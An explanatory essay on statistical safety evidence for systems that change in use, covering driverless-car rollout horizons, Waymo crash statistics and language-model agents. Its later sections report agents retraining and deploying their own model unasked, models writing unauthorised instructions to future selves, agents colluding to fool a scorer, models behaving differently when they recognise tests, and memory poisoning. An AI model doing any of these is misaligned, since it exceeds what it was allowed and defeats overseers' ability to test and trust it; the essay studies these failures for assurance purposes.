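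| Prior confidence that there is no safety-relevant fault | Horizon at 95% confidence, as a multiple of past operation | Same horizon in calendar time, for a fleet growing at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 3 | 1.0 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.1 |

The horizon is very sensitive to the prior. Raising the prior from 90% to 93% more than triples the horizon, and evidence about a car's design would probably not be precise enough to support one figure but not the other. An assessor who is 95% confident at the start doesn't need the operating record. The method is therefore most convincing for short horizons, where the operating record adds more to the result.

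### Planning a rollout

Bishop and colleagues use the method to plan production. In one example, with the same 92% prior, five vehicles run for two years on a controlled site such as a mine. The horizon would then be ten years if the fleet stayed at five. Adding ten vehicles a month cuts it to about ten months, while adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. In both cases, the horizon grows again as the larger fleet builds up its own record.

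Ordinary cars on public roads are too complex for anyone to believe that p is zero, so Bishop and colleagues suggest a prior belief that p is below some very small value, and treating p as zero for a short early period. In their example, the decision maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance of no accident. The horizon is then three times past operation, so one car can run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After these 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can run for another 4.3 months. The approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million km. After that, the operator needs further evidence, for example from simulation.

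A single accident invalidates the horizon because it disproves the belief that p is zero. Discarding the horizon is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that something is wrong, but not once a fleet has driven so far that even an acceptable car should have had an accident. Fixing the fault behind each accident or near miss may help. Bishop and colleagues cite a proof that the total number of accidents is limited if such fixes work often enough, but they warn that fixes to a machine-learning system may just make p go up and down.

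### When the system changes midway

The horizon, like the rule of three, is based on the assumptions that p is constant and that future trips will resemble past ones. A single test car can't sample every region where a large fleet will drive. Bishop and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold in factories and mines, where operators avoid changing critical systems. For cars on public roads, they expect the model to apply only for short periods between upgrades.

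If the assessor restarts the count after a midway update, the horizon drops to zero. The only remaining guarantee is the original 92%, and only if that belief also holds for the new version. Bishop and colleagues would count the old record in full if the developer convincingly shows that the change did not reduce safety. They had not yet worked out how to combine the horizon with the methods for updates that are only probably harmless.

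If the assessor is 99% sure that an update adds no new way to fail, the update raises the chance of an accident before the horizon by at most one percentage point, from 5% to 6%. Five such updates could double it to 10%. A company that updates its cars every week could reach 10% in five weeks, so it would need far more than 99% confidence in each update.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, argues that staged schemes will not work as their supporters hope. His main objection is that they expose other road users to a risk that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable. He sees the same problem in phased updates, and would rather base each expansion on the safety case, the full argument and evidence that the car is safe, than on accumulated miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that every software update and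 every change in the environment could invalidate earlier experience.

The objection about updates is largely right, and Bishop and colleagues concede much of it in their own conditions. Strigini, one of those colleagues, accepts that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, in a reply quoted by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini still finds the calculation useful because it shows whether a claim would hold in the best case. If a company's record is too short to support its claim when nothing changes, it is certainly too short when the software changes every week.

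The objection about risk to the public is harder to answer with statistics. An operator can use the horizon to estimate how large the risk is, given the prior, but not to decide whether pedestrians who never agreed to the test should bear it. A 5% chance of a fatal accident may seem acceptable to an investor but not to the people who live along the route. Koopman's alternative also exposes people to risk, because a safety case for a car that relies on machine learning needs evidence from real driving, and people have to be on the road while the car collects it.

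### What the NIST proof establishes

Attackers create another kind of change, because they keep looking for inputs that a system handles badly. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a language model from answering prohibited requests. NIST said the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, and that it supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

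*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proves a narrower theorem. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. In Vassilev's version, for any program that confirms statements by checking proofs, there is a true statement related to the prohibited prompts that the program can never confirm. The proof uses the statement that every program that outputs a certain prohibited prompt is longer than some number n.

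That is a statement about how complex the prompt is, not about whether it is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its complexity. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but no harmful prompt can get past it. So the proof still needs an argument to get from "the checker can't confirm this statement" to "some harmful prompt will get through". Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. In one of its two cases, the statement about length is false, so the checker is right not to confirm it.

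The practical warning has better support from experience. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. But the proof does not show how common successful prompts are, how long attackers need to find one, or how p changes over time. It also does not show that monitoring and updating would keep p low.

According to NIST, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the system to block the ones found, and planning how to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack cost more than attackers can afford. This is sensible security practice, but it conflicts with the demand for a long record on a fixed system. Every new guardrail creates a new version of the system, so an operator who follows the advice will always rely on a version with a short record.

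## What the driverless-car record shows

The largest public record for testing this reasoning comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American urban areas. Waymo announced the results in September 2026 and had published no newer ones by late November.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which something touched its car, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked. By this measure, its cars had 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 for human drivers (95% fewer), and 183 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,024 (82% fewer).

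Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals only as error bars on charts. An exact calculation from these counts, treating the human rates as known, puts the reduction between 85% and 99% for serious crashes and between 79% and 85% for all injury crashes, which is too large in both cases for chance to explain.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes: Waymo, and human drivers over the same distance | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human drivers | Reduction in injury crashes |
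|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1, about 10 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 2, about 33 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0, about 10 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0, about 4 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0, about 2 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 3, about 58 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but this is weak evidence that its cars are safer. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

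Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A moving Waymo hit someone in circumstances where it might have been at fault in only one crash, which involved a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's failure probability therefore depends heavily on how other people drive.

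### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

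The hard part was deciding what counts as a crash. Companies had to report every driverless-car crash, however minor, to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes, including 25 that they judged would have led to a call and 39 that might have.

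The result depends on that subjective judgement. If all 372 crashes were included, Waymo's rate would be higher than the human rate. But for Waymo's rate to rise to the human one, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 crashes, or 45% of those they left out, which seems unlikely. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, the reduction would have been 88%.

Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers. But this came from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 38 times the distance and show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two results measure different kinds of crash, but the early one was too imprecise to contradict the later one.

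In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as reportable to the police may explain this. The choice of human benchmark probably matters too.

### The human rate is not fixed

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the figure at 1.27, less than a fifth of that. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises its benchmark to allow for them. The same correction would bring the IIHS figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost exactly up to Waymo's, but would raise the San Francisco figure only to about 1.9.

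Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo uses local data and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. Waymo's approach is a fairer comparison for its own driving, but its headline figure depends on that choice. With the benchmark of 1.9 for San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%.

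The human benchmark also changes from year to year. In the IIHS data, the human crash rate in Phoenix rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles between 2023 and 2024, although the number of crashes fell slightly. The rate rose because the official estimate of miles driven fell by 18%. In San Francisco, the estimate rose by 29% and the crash rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage. They kept the official numbers after checking that doing so made little difference to their conclusions. But a comparison for one city in one year could easily mislead, because Waymo can appear to improve relative to human drivers when the estimate of human mileage falls.

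Some critics object to using the average human driver as the standard. Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a Streetsblog USA headline calls the bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans' doesn't make a car safe, but they defend the average driver as a useful baseline. Waymo replies that the average driver represents the status quo that its cars would change. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which it had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The study doesn't show whether Waymo also does better than sober, attentive drivers.

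Driverless taxis often travel empty, and nearly half the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This inflates the reduction in injuries, but probably not by much, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the Waymo.

### Why deaths are harder to count

At Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of having none. So even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of showing with 95% confidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers. The same miles are more than enough to measure injury crashes, because human drivers would have had over a thousand.

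At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymos in that period. Humanoid Liability's unofficial *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists one death in a San Francisco collision in January 2025. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital.

Waymo's published totals don't show deaths separately. They count fatal crashes under "serious injury or worse", a category that relies on police reports. If Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the crash as unknown. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

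The rate of 1.09 also counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts every fatal crash that one of its cars is in. If two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash. The human rate should therefore count vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 such human-driven vehicles over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in a fatal crash about six times in Waymo's 271 million miles.

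| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance of so few at 1.09 per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at 2.2 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 21% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 43% | 6.3% |

With the better benchmark, one fatal crash would have supported the claim that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but two do not. The upper 95% confidence bound is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. The claim is weak either way because a single crash changes whether the data support it, and a third known death would weaken it further.

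There is good reason not to apply the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths. In the human data, roughly one serious crash in ten is fatal. At that rate, Waymo's three serious crashes would suggest about 0.3 fatal ones, but there have been at least two. These numbers are far too small to show that Waymo's crashes are unusually deadly.

Waymo also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, but the test didn't cover mistakes that only software would make, because human drivers caused all the original crashes.

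### How much of the record belongs to the current software

All these figures pool every version of the software since the service began. Waymo defends this by arguing that dividing the miles would leave too few in each part for a reliable comparison. It also points out that much of the total is recent. In Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, about 92 million of the 263 million miles date from the first half of 2026. But many versions of the software may have driven even those miles.

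Waymo does not appear to publish a release schedule, so its pace can only be estimated from scattered evidence. Its former rival Cruise announced releases dated 31 July, 18 August and 4 September 2023, about one every two and a half weeks, in two blog posts, *07.31.2023 & 08.18.23* and *09.04.23*. Waymo (2023) wrote that a single update could solve a problem from a couple of weeks earlier, such as heavy fog in San Francisco.

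Different software versions can also run in the fleet at the same time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E034* (2025), Waymo released software on 7 November 2024 that made collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers much less likely, but the whole fleet did not have it until 26 December. An urgent fix can spread faster. After Waymos had driven past stopped school buses, the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

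In March 2026, Waymo put its driving at over 4 million miles a week. If one version ran the whole fleet for two and a half weeks, it would cover about 10 million miles. The table shows the strongest claims that a version's own miles could support at 95% confidence. It assumes that injury crashes occur at Waymo's average rate and that there are no serious or fatal ones:

| Time in use | Miles | Injury crashes | Claim about injury crashes | Upper limit on serious crashes | Upper limit on fatal crashes |
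|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 million | 3 | At least 49% fewer than human drivers | 3.5 times the human rate | 34 times the human rate |
| 2.5 weeks | 10 million | 7 | At least 65% fewer | 1.4 times | 14 times |
| 7 weeks | 28 million | 19 | At least 74% fewer | Half | 5 times |

A company of Waymo's size can check in about a week that a new version still causes far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. To show that the version also has fewer serious crashes, the fleet must drive 14 million miles without one, which takes three and a half weeks. For fatal crashes, the fleet must drive 136 million miles without one, which takes about eight months, and Waymo will probably have replaced the software several times by then. These times double if the version runs on only half the fleet.

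The pooled total would be slow to reveal a bad release. If the latest version had caused injury crashes as often as human drivers over its 10 million miles, it would have had about 38 instead of 7, but the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Tracking that version separately would have revealed the problem within days.

There is some evidence that this hasn't happened. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at the end of 2025, and it was still 82% in the figures to March, published in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and in those to June. So the cars must have been about as safe in 2026 as before, on average. But an update that only made rare fatal mistakes more common would not show up in this figure.

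Waymo says it approves new software through a review process, not on the basis of its crash record. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicles. Waymo (2025) describes a steering committee and a Safety Board that check whether the remaining risk meets targets set beforehand. In the company's view, its good crash record builds confidence in this process, and so in future decisions made through it.

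The argument is reasonable, but it makes each release a single trial. If Waymo had made 100 releases and none had been seriously harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of future releases could still be seriously harmful. At one release every two and a half weeks, that could mean a harmful release every 19 months. Waymo can confirm from road data that a release did not raise injuries much, but it can't do the same for deaths. The evidence on deaths for the current version therefore comes mainly from Waymo's internal tests, which outsiders can't check from the crash data.

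### New cities, new roads and missing events

The conditions are changing along with the software. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without a human at the wheel in Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and in August it opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston. The safety figures do not yet include any of these cities, or the death of a man in Dallas that August. Police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) said that a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

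Soon after Waymo enters a new city, it can support a claim about injuries there without relying on its record in older cities. At Austin's rates, 3 million miles would give it a 98% chance of showing that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Gathering enough data on deaths in a single city could take years.

The record also combines different vehicles, using both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers both generations, after an empty car encountered an impassable flooded road in April 2026.

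Freeways are a larger change. Waymo leaves them out of its comparison because it has driven too few freeway miles, and Teoh and colleagues excluded them because driverless Waymos didn't yet use freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026), a fault that hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not have revealed.

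*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Understanding AI describes a crash that supports their criticism. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people reported back pain. Waymo's figures exclude the crash because nothing touched the Waymo, and would have excluded it even if something had, because it happened on a freeway.

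Waymo has a sound reason for excluding crashes in which its car was not hit, since police data on human drivers also omit such vehicles. But driverless cars may contribute to these crashes more often than human drivers do, for example by stopping in the wrong place, and the exclusion would then favour them. Counting these crashes separately would fix this, even without a human rate to compare them with.

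Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Snow could be the next test, because the cities Waymo announced in July include Denver, where it is common.

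## Language-model agents that change while in use

An agent built on a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks in many steps. It can change between one task and the next, sometimes through its own actions, whereas Waymo decides when its cars get new software. A trial is one task, and a failure might be leaking a password, deleting a folder or helping with a crime.

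### What changes in a deployed agent

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to complete a task). They describe self-improvement as a rule that runs after each task:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the four parts at task i, τᵢ is the record of what the agent did, and rᵢ is the feedback it received. Whenever θ changes, the agent becomes a new version that no test has covered. Its users and the websites it visits also change, which alters the operational profile but not the version.

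| What changes | Example | New version? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider replaces the model, or the agent retrains it | Yes |
| Instructions and code | A developer edits the standing instructions that the model reads before each task | Yes |
| Tools | The agent writes a script and saves it for later tasks | Yes |
| Stored memory | The agent notes that customers liked a refund | Yes |
| Users | People start giving the agent legal work | No, but the operational profile changes |
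| Websites and documents | An attacker hides instructions in a web page | No, unless the agent saves what it read |

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on its user's own computer and has access to the user's files, credentials and online services. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remembering More, Risking More* that it keeps its memory in plain text files, which it reads and edits directly. Two people who install the same release in the morning could therefore have different versions by the evening. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a single interaction can affect an agent's behaviour long after the original context has gone.

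Agents can also change their own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* describes one that edited itself and went from solving 17% to 53% of a sample of programming tasks. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this to the source code of the whole agent system, although they say most agents in use still wait for human developers to fix recurring failures.

Some changes are invisible to outsiders. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would deliberately answer some requests about AI research less effectively, without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have included about three affected ones, and a tester outside those organisations would probably have seen none. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers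 protested.

### Ten thousand clean tasks and a million uses

Suppose testers freeze an agent and run it on 10,000 tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that its chance of failure per task is at most 3 in 10,000. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows an average of 300,000 failures a day.

To support an average of at most one failure in a million uses, the testers need 3 million tasks with no failures. For a 95% chance of no failure in a million uses, the probability of failure per use (p) must be at most about 5 in 100 million, and showing that takes 58 million tasks with no failures.

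Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to close this gap by forecasting rare failures. Most test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, and an ordinary test records only whether each answer was a failure. But a model usually gives different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one another time. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. The failure probability p is the average of these probabilities over all queries in real use.

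The method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the expected use, typically 100 to 1,000.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability. For one specific harmful sentence, a single pass through the model is enough, because the model calculates the probability of every word it might write. For harmful answers in general, testers have to sample many answers and count the bad ones.
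3. Fit a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least qₙ, then for large n

log(1/qₙ) = C × n^(−k)

where the constants C and k come from the fit. In a toy example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in n has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase should reduce it by another third:

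| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly produce no failures, and the rule of three would then allow up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Adding up the probabilities on the curve gives a forecast of about one failure. The forecast is much more precise because it takes into account how close the model came to failing, but it assumes the curve continues in the same way.

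### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these and compared them with the results on larger ones. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample instead of just its highest values. The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

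| Quantity forecast | Average error, curve fitted to the ten highest | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in 10,000 to 90,000 queries | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

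The factor of 50 seems worse than the typical forecast error, because 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. That share was 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 queries in use. The method underestimated the highest probability, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these forecasts concerned one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. Their forecasts of whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their estimates of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average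 of five percentage points, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently in a real task.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a danger needs more work before release, but it isn't a confidence bound. The curve depends on ten queries, so one unusual query can change it substantially. If the highest probability in the toy example had been 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would have risen from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 6.

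An update can have the same effect, because C and k describe one model's answers to one population of queries. Testers can measure the elicitation probabilities again after each update, which takes far less work than running millions of new trials. A change in users is harder to detect. Suppose one query in 5,000 comes from a new group of users, and the model fails on half of those queries. That adds 100 failures per million uses, when the forecast was about one, and testers could not have predicted the increase from the old sample. Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

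Each measurement also takes more computation with agents. A single pass through a language model can give the probability of a sentence, but to estimate the chance that an agent deletes a folder at some point in a 50-step task, testers usually have to run the whole task many times.

### Safety before and after an agent learns

Shao and colleagues measured directly how much safety changes when agents learn. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and saved the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these saved strategies. In another, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for programming tasks. The last column shows what happened when they added a simple instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules:

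| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Both changes were unrelated to harmful requests. The improved workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. It tended to give the most weight to the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

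Safety can deteriorate gradually or suddenly. Shao and colleagues let two models train themselves for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined steadily. The safety of a customer service agent with a growing memory was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

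This matters for the drift floor, which assumes that p can change only slightly from one trial to the next. An assessor might be able to justify a drift rate for slow self-training, but not for a memory in which one note can change the agent's policy. Each check used only ten test queries, enough to reveal a collapse but not a tenfold rise in a rare failure.

Other results from Shao and colleagues are weaker evidence about the effects of change. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool made for the first task might be unsafe in the second, and on average 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. They also offered agents 371 software projects with hidden malicious code, and the most cautious model refused only 7.3%. These are serious weaknesses, but a frozen agent that made or downloaded the same tools would have them too.

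### Separating memory from everything else

A rise in failures over time doesn't prove that memory caused the rise. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated, but they also accumulated for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

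The researchers therefore froze the memory at several points and tested the agent on the same requests with each frozen copy, without letting it save anything new. They counted a violation only if the agent responded safely without memory, responded unsafely with it, and had taken the unsafe content from memory. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might use one patient's records to answer another patient's question.

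The study tested eight memory designs, with 40 requests at each measurement point, on simulated work at a medical practice and a university and on Enron emails. On the simulated work, designs that searched the whole history reached violation rates of 30% to 50% as memory grew, while a design that kept only recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The upward trend remained largely intact when past messages were shuffled, so the main cause was the content of the memory rather than its order.

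These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. Besides its practical advantage, a memory that forgets may therefore keep p within a narrow band, which would let an assessor use a longer record.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, on 20 software tasks that could expose a password. They filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) of harmless, unrelated notes. Violations rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the danger. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. That is a difference of two tasks versus six, which is weak evidence that one platform is safer. The rise in all seven combinations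 is better evidence that the amount of memory matters.

Both experiments used harmless histories. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) included misleading ones, such as memories planted by attackers and biased feedback from users. Safety fell substantially, and fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough protection. An agent can also mislead itself. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI models in training put unauthorised instructions into the summaries they wrote to continue long tasks.

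A check on what the agent retrieves can catch many of these failures before the agent acts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97% to 98% of memory-related violations, but judging from its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false. An operator could respond to a warning by running the task without memory, so a false warning would do fairly little harm.

### An agent that replaced its own model

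An agent's weights can change during use even if its operator controls its memory. The security company Irregular reported such a case in September 2026 in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. One downloadable model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into an invented query language and got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem.

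Although nobody had mentioned training, the agent identified the shared model as the cause, trained it on examples of the new language, and deployed the new model. This changed the application and every future copy of the agent. In further experiments, Irregular showed that this kind of training could remove a refusal the model had learned, and could make it memorise sensitive information and later repeat it.

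The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Agents were more likely to suggest training when they had this access, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models often suggested training but were less reliable at completing it.

Freezing a version requires technical controls as well as a policy. If the agent can't write to the stored weights, or if a separate program compares their digital fingerprint with that of the tested version before every task, the operator at least knows which version is running. Future agents may not need training tools to change their weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes models that edit them directly.

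### Graders that make mistakes

All these experiments depend on something to decide whether each trial failed. People are too slow to judge thousands of long tasks, so testers often use another language model. If this grader misses a share m of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe trials, the share of trials it flags is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

When failures are rare, nearly all the flags are false. With a failure rate p of 1 in 10,000 and a false-flag rate f of 1%, a test of 10,000 tasks produces about one real failure and 100 false flags. People can check 101 tasks, but in a test of 3 million they would have to check about 30,000.

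Missed failures are more dangerous because nobody reviews trials that the grader passes. If a grader misses 9% of failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 clean trials rises only from 3 to 3.3 in 10,000. But graders may miss particular kinds of failure every time, such as a password leaked in a log file that the grader never opens.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared their grader with human judges on 855 cases and found about 91% agreement. That agreement is high enough to detect a rise from 10% to 40%. It is little evidence of how well the grader would detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, because the sample would be unlikely to contain one. For OpenClaw, they avoided this problem by planting unique strings in place of passwords and having a program search for them in the agent's answers, files and tool calls. This makes the count almost exact, but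 only for leaks that copy the string unchanged.

An agent may also try to fool its scorer. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged messages and used them to coordinate attempts to fool an automated scorer. Their trials were therefore not independent, and a high score could be the result of fooling the scorer.

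### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a driverless car, a language model may behave differently when a trial counts towards a safety claim. OpenAI and other developers have reported models whose written reasoning mentions that they may be in a test. If a model behaves more carefully when a task looks like a test, the tests don't represent real use, even if testers copied the real mix of tasks perfectly.

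Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and never fails those, but otherwise behaves as it does in use. Only the unrecognised tests then provide evidence, and the 95% bound after n clean trials becomes

3 / [(1 − r) × n]

If the model recognises 90% of tests, 10,000 tasks without a failure limit p to 3 in 1,000, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses, compared with 300 if it recognises none. If it recognises every test, those tasks put no limit on p. Counting how often the model mentions a test gives only a minimum for r, because it may suspect a test without writing that down.

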